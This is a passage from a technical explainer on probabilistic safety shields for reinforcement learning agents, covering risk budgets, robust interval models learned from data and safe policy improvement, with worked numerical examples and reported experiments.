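A designer therefore has to weaken one of the two properties. Heck and colleagues propose an *optimistic* shield, which is strongly permissive, and a *pessimistic* shield, which is strongly safe. Both shields keep a running total for the current run and make an assumption about what the policy would have done in other runs.

The optimistic shield adds up the *incurred risk*, which measures how much more dangerous the policy has been than the safest possible policy. At each step, it calculates

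(probability of the run so far) × (ρ(s, π) − ρ(s)).

Here ρ(s) is the smallest possible risk from state s, without a time limit, and ρ(s, π) is the risk of following π for one step and the safest policy afterwards. The shield allows the policy's choice while the sum of these terms is at most ε − ρ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions.

In the example with states A, B and C, the limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the policy takes the risky action in A with probability 0.5, the risk after this choice is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is then 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, so the shield allows this choice. A policy that always takes the risky action in A incurs 0.09, which is also within the limit. If the agent survives and the policy proposes the risky action in B as well, that adds 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The total of 0.171 exceeds the limit, so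 the shield makes the agent take the cautious action in B.

The optimistic shield thus stops this agent from taking both risks. But a policy can stay below the limit by spreading its risk over several paths. Suppose it takes the risky action in A half the time and always takes the risky action in B. The total is 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855 on runs where it took the risky action in A and survived, and 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09 on runs where it was cautious in A. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, yet the policy fails with probability 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305.

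This explains why the shield is strongly permissive but not strongly safe. A policy's total excess risk is the sum of the terms on all the paths it might take. If that total is within the limit, so is the sum on any single path, and the shield never changes a safe policy. But every path can be within the limit even when the policy's total exceeds it. In the two-track example, continuing to drive carries a risk of 0.5 on either track. This is exactly the limit, so the optimistic shield allows it and the cart falls every time.

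The pessimistic shield starts from the risk of the most dangerous policy and adds up how much the actual policy has reduced it. In the example with A, B and C, the largest possible risk is 0.271, and the policy must reduce it by 0.071 before the shield lets it take risks. Taking the cautious action half the time in A reduces the risk by only 0.5 × (0.271 − 0.19) = 0.0405. The shield therefore makes the agent take the cautious action every time, which reduces the risk by 0.081. It can then allow the risky action in B, and the final risk is 0.19.

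On the two tracks, the most dangerous policy fails with probability 1 and the designer accepts a risk of 0.5, so each run must reduce the risk by 0.5. On the left track, stopping reduces it by 0.5 and driving on doesn't reduce it, so the shield makes the cart stop. The same happens on the right track, so the final risk is 0, below the accepted 0.5.

### Building a shield from recorded choices

A better shield for the two tracks would let the cart drive on when it is on the left and stop it when it is on the right. The risk would then be at most 0.5 under any policy. Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it is strongly safe and no other strongly safe shield allows all the same policies plus at least one more. The opposite shield, which lets the cart drive on only when it is on the right, is also saturated. So is one that lets the cart drive on with probability up to 0.3 on the left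 and up to 0.7 on the right. None of these shields is better than the others for every policy, so a designer has to decide where the agent may take risks.

Heck and colleagues make this decision with recorded data. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of the choices an agent proposed, each with the history that led to it. For each choice, their program adds permission and calculates the failure probability of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow. It keeps the permission only if this probability is at most ε. The shield is therefore strongly safe at every stage, and it approaches a saturated shield as the log grows.

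Which actions the program allows depends on the order of the log. If the first entry is driving on to the left, the program adds it, which raises the worst-case risk to 0.5. It then rejects driving on to the right, because that would raise the worst-case risk to 1. If the entries come in the opposite order, the program adds driving on to the right and rejects driving on to the left. An unhelpful choice early in the log can therefore use up risk that the agent needs later.

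The shield can also grow while the agent is working. This *online* version blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. After the episode, the program checks the choice and, if it passes, allows it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield in the middle of an episode, as soon as the program has checked a choice, breaks the guarantee. Suppose the shield permits only stopping and the policy always drives on. If the switch sends the cart left, the program calculates that driving on to the left gives a worst-case risk of 0.5 and permits it. If the switch sends the cart right, the program starts from the same original shield, gets the same risk for driving on to the right, and permits that. Each check is correct, but the cart falls whichever way it goes. Updating only between episodes prevents this, because the shield's rules for both tracks are then fixed before the switch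 is thrown.

### How these shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks: the slippery corridor with a pit, a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, and a smaller and a larger drone delivery task. For each task, they used one agent trained only for reward, one more timid and one that acted at random. The table shows the results for the agents trained only for reward, with a threshold of 0.2. The last two columns give the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

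| Task | Risk, no shield | Risk, additive shield | Risk, online shield | Unchanged, zero-risk shield | Unchanged, online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2% | 94% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.062 | 77% | 87% |
| Smaller drone task | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 21% | 54% |
| Larger drone task | 0.912 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 16% | 73% |

In the power-management task, the older additive shield changed none of the agent's choices at any threshold tested, so the risk stayed at 0.479. The online shield reduced it to 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062 for thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2.

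In the larger drone task, the additive shield kept the risk below 0.2 and left 92% of the agent's choices unchanged, compared with 73% for the online shield. But when the agent in that task acted at random, the risk was 0.016 with a threshold of 0.01 and 0.101 with a threshold of 0.05, so a designer would have to test the additive shield with each new agent.

The theorem implies that a strongly safe shield must sometimes interfere with policies that are already safe. The online shield did so in the corridor, where it changed 6% of the agent's choices even though the agent's risk of 0.125 was already within the threshold of 0.2. It did so again in the power-management task, where it unnecessarily reduced the timid agent's risk from 0.063 to almost 0.

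The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the zero-risk shield in every test. The optimistic shield often exceeded the threshold. With it, the random agent in the larger drone task had a risk of about 0.78 at all three thresholds. In the power-management task, the reported risk with the optimistic shield was about 0.16, far below the unshielded agent's 0.479, even though the shield changed almost none of the agent's choices. The drop probably comes from the measurement, because Heck and colleagues estimated the shielded risk from simulated 50-step episodes but calculated the unshielded risk from the model. They also used simulation for the online shield, but they calculated the risks for the shield built from logs, and these stayed within the thresholds too.

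Remembering whole histories requires data and memory. In most tasks, the shield built from logs needed about 40,000 recorded steps to come close to its final permissiveness. The online shield handled about 700 to 1,800 decisions per second and used less than 500 MB of memory. A simpler shield that considers only the current state was slightly more permissive in the power-management task. But in the corridor, with a threshold of 0.1, it left only 2% of the choices unchanged, compared with 20% for the online shield. Heck and colleagues did not report how much reward the agents earned, and these percentages do not measure it.

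### Letting the agent divide its risk

The shields above depend on either guessing or restricting what the policy would do on paths the agent has not taken. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent supplies that information itself.

They add a *budget* q to the state, which is the largest failure probability that the agent may have from that point on. The budget starts at ε. At each step, the agent chooses a probability distribution over its actions and also a budget q(s′) for every state s′ that could come next. Its choice has to meet two conditions:

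- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most q.
- Each next budget q(s′) is at least ρ(s′), the smallest possible risk from that state.

Failure states have ρ = 1, so an action that leads directly to failure with probability 0.1 uses at least 0.1 of the budget.

On the two tracks, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it before the switch is thrown. It can assign 1 to the left track and 0 to the right, so that it may continue on the left track but must stop on the right. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to both and continue with probability up to 0.5 on either track. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.5.

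The budget also prevents the agent from repeating a risk too often. In the example with A, B and C, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the risky action in A, its budget in B can be at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2. The risky action in B would require 0.19, so the agent has to be cautious there. If it is cautious in A, it still has a budget of 0.2 in B and may take the risky action there.

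The safety proof uses induction on n to show that an agent in state s with budget q enters F within n steps with probability at most q. This is true for n = 0, because the probability is 0 outside F and the budget is 1 inside it. If the bound holds for n steps, then from each next state s′ the agent fails within n more steps with probability at most q(s′). Its probability of failing within n + 1 steps is therefore at most the average of the next budgets, which is at most q. Since the bound holds for every n, it also holds without a time limit.

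The recursion for ρₙ approaches ρ from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate, and the agent could then enter a state with a budget that no policy can keep to. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes upper bounds and gradually lowers them towards ρ. The bounds must be such that every state has at least one action for which the average bound over the next states is no higher than the current state's bound, which guarantees that the agent always has a permitted choice.

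### Why the budgets do not contradict the theorem

The theorem covers shields that receive only the history and the policy's proposed action. Under the budget method, the agent must also commit in advance to how much risk it will take on each branch. On the left track, the shield can then distinguish a policy that would stop on the right track from one that would drive on, because the two must divide their budgets differently.

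The shield does not interfere with a safe policy that gives each next state a budget equal to the policy's probability of failing from there, because these budgets meet both conditions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) describe the budget as a monitor's memory, which the agent updates through extra actions. They prove that the shield admits all safe policies and only safe policies.

These two results resemble strong safety and strong permissiveness, but they apply to policies that choose budgets as well as actions. To get budgets for an existing policy that outputs only actions, someone would have to calculate its failure probability from each state, which requires a model and access to the policy. If the calculation is wrong, the agent still stays within ε, but the shield may restrict it unnecessarily. The method is therefore best suited to agents that learn with the budgets from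 the start.

For such agents, the 2025 paper also proves that if the shield uses the exact values of ρ, the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment, even if safe policies there may depend on the whole history. If the shield uses upper bounds on ρ instead, the best achievable reward approaches this optimum as the bounds approach ρ, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ε.

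### Results with budgets

The experiments combined the budget shield with PPO. In one task, the agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty without using its fast connection on more than half of the 40 steps. The other tasks involved grids with bombs, bridges over lava and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The risk threshold was 0.001 for the buffer task, 0.05 for the bomb task and 0.01 for the rest. For Pac-Man, the safety model left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states.

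The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task. In the bomb and bridge tasks, it reached or came very close to the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the unshielded agent took the short, dangerous route. Part of the delay may come from the method, since the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

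The researchers also tested constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of PPO, both of which limit an expected cost. Both methods appeared to learn the safety constraint but failed to optimise the reward in any task. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.5, constrained policy optimisation found a good policy for the buffer and for one of the bomb grids, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. The Lagrangian method still failed on both. These results are averages over only three runs. The comparison also favours the shield, because it had an exact model of the safety-relevant dynamics, while the other two methods had to learn from experience which actions were dangerous.

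A shield that allows some risk needs accurate probabilities. If gusts came on 2% of steps instead of 1%, the risk of parking in cell 8 for 20 steps would be 6.0% instead of 1.7%. A shield that assumed 1% and had a risk threshold of 5% would wrongly let the cart park there, and it could not detect the error from its own calculations. *ProSh* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the budget method to environments whose probabilities are unknown.

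## Building the safe region from data

Designers rarely know the transition probabilities exactly. More often, they estimate them by counting transitions in a record of the machine's behavior. A short record can easily lead to the error in the last example, where the shield uses a gust rate of 1% but the true rate is 2%.

Suppose the designer watches a parked cart for 100 steps. If gusts truly occur on 2% of steps, the chance of counting at most one is about 40%. The estimate is then 1% or less, and the shield lets the cart park in cell 8 without any sign that the risk is above the threshold.

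In a larger model, such an error is almost certain to occur somewhere. If the designer estimates the gust rate separately on ten tracks like this one, the chance that at least one estimate is 1% or less is over 99%. Overestimates on the other tracks do not compensate, because if parking in cell 8 earns a high reward, an agent that learns from reward will find a track where the shield wrongly permits it.

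### Intervals and the worst case

An *interval MDP* replaces each unknown transition probability with a lower and an upper bound, such as "a gust comes with probability between 0.005 and 0.02". A *robust MDP* is more general. For each state s and action a, it has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state, and the set can have any shape. In an interval MDP, 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution whose probabilities lie within the bounds.

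Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the robust model as a game between the agent, which picks an action, and an opponent called nature, which picks the worst distribution in the set. In the safety game behind the zero-risk shield, the opponent chose the outcome itself. Here it chooses only the odds. The recursion for the smallest achievable risk therefore gains a maximum:

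ρₙ(s) = minₐ max Σ P(s′) ρₙ₋₁(s′), where the maximum runs over all P in 𝒫(s, a).

As before, ρₙ is 1 in the failure set, and ρ₀ is 0 everywhere else. If every set of distributions contains the true one, the result is never lower than the true minimum risk.

For intervals, the maximum is easy to calculate. Each next state starts with its lower bound, and the remaining probability goes to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose an action can lead to three states with risks 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and their probability intervals are 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.5 and 0.3–0.7. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4. The first state can take only 0.2 of that, so the second gets the other 0.2. The worst distribution is therefore 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with a risk of 0.19. Point estimates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would give a risk of 0.13. A shield with a threshold of 0.15 would allow the action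 if it used the point estimates but block it if it used the intervals.

The recursion picks the worst-case probabilities separately for every state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. This can be unrealistic, because the same wind blows along the whole track but the recursion may use a gust rate of 2% in cell 8 and 0.5% in cell 3. Picking them separately can only raise the calculated risk, so the shield remains valid but may be stricter than necessary.

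### How many observations an interval needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval. After N observations of an action in a state, the observed frequency of an outcome lies within

η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of its true probability, except with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.001, ln(2/δ) is about 7.6, so 100 observations give ±0.195. An interval of ±0.02 takes about 9,500 observations, because halving the width takes four times as much data.

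A single wrong interval can invalidate the shield, so the designer has to divide the allowed probability of error among all the uncertain transitions. With 50 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval gets an error probability of δ = 0.05/50 = 0.001. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, even if the errors are related. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats this construction as a standard result. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses it to compute a shield from a fixed set of records, then combines the shield with safe policy improvement.

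Dividing the error among more transitions adds relatively few observations per action. With 5,000 transitions instead of 50, δ falls to 0.00001, and an interval of ±0.02 takes about 15,300 observations instead of 9,500. The total grows mainly because there are more actions to observe. If each action has two possible outcomes, the small model has 25 state-action pairs and needs about 240,000 observations in total, while the large one has 2,500 pairs and needs about 38 million.

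Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary for rare events because its width is the same for a frequency of 1% as for one of 50%. Suppose the designer counts gusts on 1% of 9,500 steps. The upper bound is 3%, which gives a 12% risk for parking in cell 8 for 20 steps, so the shield forbids it. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which uses the exact binomial distribution, has an upper bound of about 1.4% for the same data and confidence. This lowers the calculated risk to about 3%, so the shield allows the cart to park. With Hoeffding's interval, the designer would need almost 60,000 observations before the shield allowed it.

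### What the data cannot establish

Observations can show that an event is rare but cannot rule it out. After 100 steps without a gust, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the gust probability, at the same confidence, still extends to 7.3%. If the model had to allow for an unseen jump over the cliff from every cell, the worst-case risk without a time limit would be 1 everywhere.

Galesloot and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows the *graph* of the MDP, meaning which states can follow each action, and has to learn only the probabilities. In the cart example, the designer knows that a gust pushes the cart one cell and never two.

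Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider the case where the designer knows only a minimum probability p_min that every possible transition has. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, no possible outcome has been missed, except with the small probability that an interval is wrong. For an action that has always had the same outcome, with p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes 757 observations. But p_min is an assumption. A brake that fails once in a million uses violates it, and 757 observations would almost certainly not include a failure.

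The designer also has to specify which states are failures and choose states that satisfy the Markov assumption. The probabilities must be the same when the agent runs as they were during recording. If the designer records gusts in summer and the agent runs in a windier winter, more summer data will narrow the interval around probabilities that are wrong for winter.

### A shield for every model that fits the data

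*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026, combines intervals with violation budgets. The construction has three steps:

1. Sample every action in every state of the safety model and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition.
2. Run the worst-case recursion to get an upper bound β(s) on the risk from each state. If β exceeds the risk threshold in the starting state, the data are not good enough for a shield.
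3. Let the agent divide its budget among the possible next states, as in the version for known probabilities, but require that the average of the next budgets stay within the current budget under the worst distribution in 𝒫(s, a).

By the soundness theorem, every policy that follows these rules keeps its failure probability within the threshold for any distributions the intervals allow. If all the intervals are correct, those distributions include the real environment's, so the guarantee holds there both during and after training.

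The threshold limits the agent's failure probability, while the confidence describes how likely the data are to produce a shield that meets this limit. With a threshold of 1% and a confidence of 95%, up to one data set in twenty may produce a shield that allows a failure probability above 1%. An agent using such a shield could keep exceeding the threshold, because the error in the shield persists from one run to the next.

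A second theorem guarantees that, if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe in every model within the intervals. The shield may exclude policies that are safe in the real environment but not in all these models, though this loss disappears as the intervals shrink. If the safety model leaves out some features of the task, the theorem also requires that the history of the remaining features determine the full history. Otherwise the best safe policy might choose its risks based on features that the shield does not observe.

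The bound on the loss is loose. Suppose returns lie between −10 and 10, the discount factor is 0.9, some policy meets the safety requirement with a margin of 0.1 in the worst case, and the learned distributions are off by at most 0.01. The bound is then almost 16. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the shield reduces reward with a realistic amount of data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran six, with an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state and action.

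| Task | Safety requirement | Accepted risk | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast connection at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, second version | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Grid with bombs and medics | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 0.01 | 4,950 |
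| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 0.05 | 4,624 |
| Pac-Man with slipping | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The experiments compared shields based on the exact probabilities, on point estimates, on intervals with a known graph, and on intervals with only p_min known. Both kinds of interval shield met the safety requirements wherever there were enough data to build them. The shields based on point estimates often missed the requirements with small and moderate samples. Agents using them still often earned high rewards, for example in Pac-Man, so a designer looking only at the reward would have preferred the faulty shield.

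The interval shields needed more data. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples were too small to build one. With somewhat more data, the agents were safer than required and earned less reward. With large samples, they came close to the reward possible with exact probabilities.

These results average three runs, with 15 test episodes for each safety estimate. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes would still pass all 15 about 46% of the time, so the tests could barely check a 1% limit. The proof is the main evidence for the strictest task. The failures of the point-estimate shields are easier to see in so few episodes.

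### Collecting the first data safely

The samples for these shields came from a simulator that could start from any state, so the proof covers the real machine only if the simulator has the same probabilities as the machine. For Pac-Man, taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair would require more than 90 million simulated steps.

Without a simulator, the designer has to collect data by trying the dangerous actions on the real system. To estimate the gust rate in cell 9 from 9,500 steps, the designer would have to keep the cart there for all 9,500, and at a gust rate of 1% it would go over the cliff about 95 times. The designer can't use a shield to prevent these falls, because building the shield requires this data.

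One approach is to start with a shield based on cautious bounds and relax it as measurements arrive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_low, φ is at most φ_high and the strongest braking command is B, the train can decelerate at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high.

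Suppose B is 1 m/s², and the engineers know that θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s needs 400 m to stop. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 235 m. The shield can then let the train brake later.

An expert uses a theorem prover to prove once that this shield is safe for all values of the bounds. The proof requires that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. A second set of proofs shows that each rule for updating the bounds from noisy measurements is valid. Together, the proofs give a probabilistic guarantee for the whole system, including while it collects its first data.

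The guarantee depends on the form of the equation, the noise model and the initial bounds, all of which the expert supplies. If the engineers could say only that θ is at least 0.05 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate would be negative, and the shield could not certify that a moving train would stop.

### Relearning the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Brorholt and colleagues assume only a known graph, with no bounds on the transition probabilities and no initial data. The agent trains by Q-learning while a program counts the transitions. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the model and computes a new shield, which allows an action if the risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows actions whose risk is within one percentage point of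 the safest action's.

This loop can stall because a robust shield blocks actions with wide intervals, so the agent never tries them and the intervals stay wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random among all actions. They also tested *optimistic* shields, which use the best case instead of the worst. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

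Neither remedy makes it safe to collect the first data. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent takes about five unshielded random steps on average. Before the first update, a robust shield also rates almost every action as too risky and uses its fallback rule. If all actions are rated equally bad, that rule allows them all.

Brorholt and colleagues do not prove a limit on the number of failures during training. One of their estimators uses Hoeffding's intervals, which contain the true model with a chosen confidence, but its estimates were sometimes too imprecise. Their default estimator updates its intervals with a different formula, which makes them narrower but does not provide that guarantee. The evidence for the method therefore consists of measurements averaged over 100 repetitions per setting.

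The improvement was large in two of the five simulated tasks. When an agent had to choose between a safe road and a dangerous, higher-reward one, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. When it had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced the failure rate from 99.2% to about 4%, close to the 4.5% of a shield computed from the true probabilities. The adaptive shield earned a reward of about 8 on this task, while the shield computed from the true probabilities earned about 20, so the adaptive shield gave up more reward than safety required.

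In an aircraft task, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the nominal 5%. The agent had collected most of its data on one imperfect route. This made the route look safer than routes with wider intervals, so the shield kept the agent on it. More frequent updates did not solve the problem in general. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced failures near the gravity well from 8.2% to zero, but reduced the reward from 12.9 to −2.3. On a task with a stationary predator, the same change raised failures from 4.0% to 9.7%.

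### Certifying a set on fresh data

An agent in a continuous space almost never visits the same state twice, so it can't estimate transition probabilities by counting outcomes in each state. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. An observation in one state then helps estimate the probabilities in others.

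The method looks for a set Ω from which some policy can keep the agent inside Ω for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the probability of staying inside by regression on the features, then subtracts a margin that is larger where relevant data are scarcer. This gives a lower bound on the probability that holds with a chosen confidence, provided that Ω is fixed before anyone looks at the data.

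This condition causes a problem because the natural procedure is to search for a large set that looks safe, and that search favours sets that happen to look safer in the data than they are. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one data set to find a candidate and an independent one to test it. If the candidate passes, the confidence statement applies. Each later enlargement needs another fresh data set or a correction for repeated testing.

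The designer must supply an initial set where the agent collects its first data, and actions that keep it there with probability at least 1 − ε per step. With ε = 0.01, the chance of leaving within 100 steps could be as high as 63%. The paper proves its result for a single candidate set and presents the complete training loop as a practical template.

The shield was tested on a version of MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With deep Q-learning, the shield raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With SARSA, the number of runs without violations also rose from 9 to 30, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20.

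The theorem does not apply to this simulated car. It assumes that features change smoothly with the state, so a tiny change in position can only slightly alter the probability of any event. But the car moves deterministically, so a tiny change in position can change the probability of landing in a given region from 0 to 1. The 30 clean runs are evidence that the method can work when the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

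### Inferring friction, mass and gravity

In other applications, the designer knows how a type of robot moves in general, but its load or the floor changes from one episode to the next. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the next state as

b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks trained in advance and then left fixed. During an episode, the program fits only the k coefficients to the latest transitions by least squares, which is fast. It finds different coefficients on a slippery floor than on a rough one.

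The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and requires a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. It sets this margin by *conformal prediction*. Given 99 earlier errors, it uses the 98th smallest as the margin, which covers the next error with probability 98% if that error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. This condition may fail when circumstances change, so Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the margin. If no sampled action has enough margin, the shield takes the one with the most.

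They prove that if the margin covers the error with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ accounts for steps without a safe action. They show only that ε̄ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound allows every step to be unsafe. If a safe action is always available, the bound is δ. With their δ of 2%, this permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The shield checks only one or two steps ahead, so the robot can enter a state where no safe action remains.

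The agents trained in simulations that varied gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping between 0.3 and 1.7, then were tested on values outside that range with more obstacles. The shield, combined with an extra safety term in training, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The results come from three training runs per method.

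The researchers first trained a policy, then ran it without a shield to record 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The networks learned from these episodes. Running a policy without a shield is harmless in a simulator, but a designer with a real robot would need another way to collect a million steps over a wide range of conditions.

### Learning from past catastrophes

Shperberg and colleagues compile a list of forbidden actions, which requires no probabilities, graph or initial safe set. They tested it on a grid where an agent walks to a goal and hidden lava sometimes covers parts of the route. Most episodes have no lava, but there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, and the agent treats the same tile in two arrangements as two separate dangers. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava.

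PPO without a shield mostly learned to stand still. With the list, it quickly found the best route, which no other tested method did, because it could learn from the common accidents without repeating them. When ten agents shared one list, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate lists and made fewer mistakes in total.

A list treats every recorded accident alike. Suppose the cart parks in cell 8 and two gusts in quick succession push it over the cliff. The list then permanently forbids parking there, however unlikely the accident was, while a much riskier action that has not yet led to an accident remains available. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a neural network could generalise from the list to similar situations. The network might block some dangerous actions before they cause an accident, but it might also block safe actions or allow a recorded mistake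 again.

A method that learns only from catastrophes cannot guarantee that it will prevent the first one. Suppose two tracks are identical except that braking in cell 4 is harmless on one and destroys the cart on the other. Until the cart brakes there, its records are the same on both tracks, so a shield that depends only on those records must treat both tracks the same way. If it allows braking in cell 4, it allows the accident on the second track, but if it forbids every untried action, the cart can never make its first move. To distinguish the tracks in advance, the shield needs other information, such as a bound on the braking force or a map of the possible transitions.

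## Improving an existing policy from recorded data

Records often come from a policy already in use, such as a hospital's treatment rule or a company's restocking rule. These records can help find a better policy, but managers hesitate to replace a rule that works with one that nobody has tried. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argues that managers need assurance that the new policy will not make the system perform worse. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, mention crop management and clinical tests, where years may pass before anyone can assess a decision.

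Safe policy improvement states the assurance formally. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π in the real environment, and let π_b be the baseline, the policy that produced the records. From these records alone, an algorithm has to compute a new policy π′ such that

P( J(π′) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the admissible error and δ is the maximum allowed probability of exceeding it, given that the recorded data vary by chance. With ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05, at most one data set in twenty may lead to a policy whose return is more than 2 below the baseline's. An algorithm that always returns the baseline meets this condition, so a useful one must also find improvements when the data support them.

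### Why the best policy on paper can be a bad one

The obvious method, estimating every transition probability from the records and computing the best policy for the estimated model, can produce a policy worse than the baseline when some actions were rarely tried. Suppose the delivery drone's baseline nearly always flies the long route, which returns 80, and has flown the short route only twice. The short route returns 95 without a crash and −1,000 with one, and 3 in 100 flights crash, so its true expected return is about 62. There is a 94% chance that neither recorded flight crashed. In that case the algorithm estimates a crash rate of zero and a return of 95, and switches to the short route.

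Laroche and colleagues measured this effect on a 25-cell grid, where the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. For each data set size, they generated 100,000 data sets and computed a policy from each. The obvious method beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large data set might contain them only once or twice, and the algorithm exploited the resulting errors.

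### The first guarantees

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) evaluates a candidate policy π′ on recorded episodes before anyone uses it. It uses *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that π′ would have been more likely to produce than π_b, the policy that recorded them. The weight of an episode is the product of π′(a | s) / π_b(a | s) over its steps, and the weighted average of the recorded returns estimates the candidate's return. The algorithm accepts the candidate only if a high-confidence lower bound on that return is high enough.

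This approach needs no model of the environment, but it works badly for long episodes. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each at each step, and the candidate always takes the first. A recorded episode of 20 steps has weight 2²⁰, or about a million, if the baseline took the first action every time, and zero otherwise. Only about one episode in a million has nonzero weight, so a much smaller data set will probably contain no evidence about the candidate. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guo and colleagues that the data these methods require grows exponentially with the length of the task.

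*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses an estimated model and a bound on its error instead. Let Ξ be the set of all models within that bound. A simple test accepts a new policy if its worst return over Ξ is at least as high as the baseline's best return over Ξ. But this compares the two policies in different environments. Suppose the baseline earns 60 in strong wind and 80 in light wind, while the new policy earns 65 and 85. The new policy is better by 5 in either wind, but the test rejects it because its worst return, 65, is less than the baseline's best, 80. The test would also reject the baseline itself, since its worst return is only 60.

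Petrik and colleagues therefore compare both policies in the same model and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ J(π, M) − J(π_b, M) ],

where J(π, M) is the return of π in model M. The result is never negative, because the baseline itself scores zero. If Ξ contains the real environment, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline.

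The best policy by this criterion may have to choose actions at random. In one of their examples, the true environment could be either of two. One action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first environment and by nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 in either environment.

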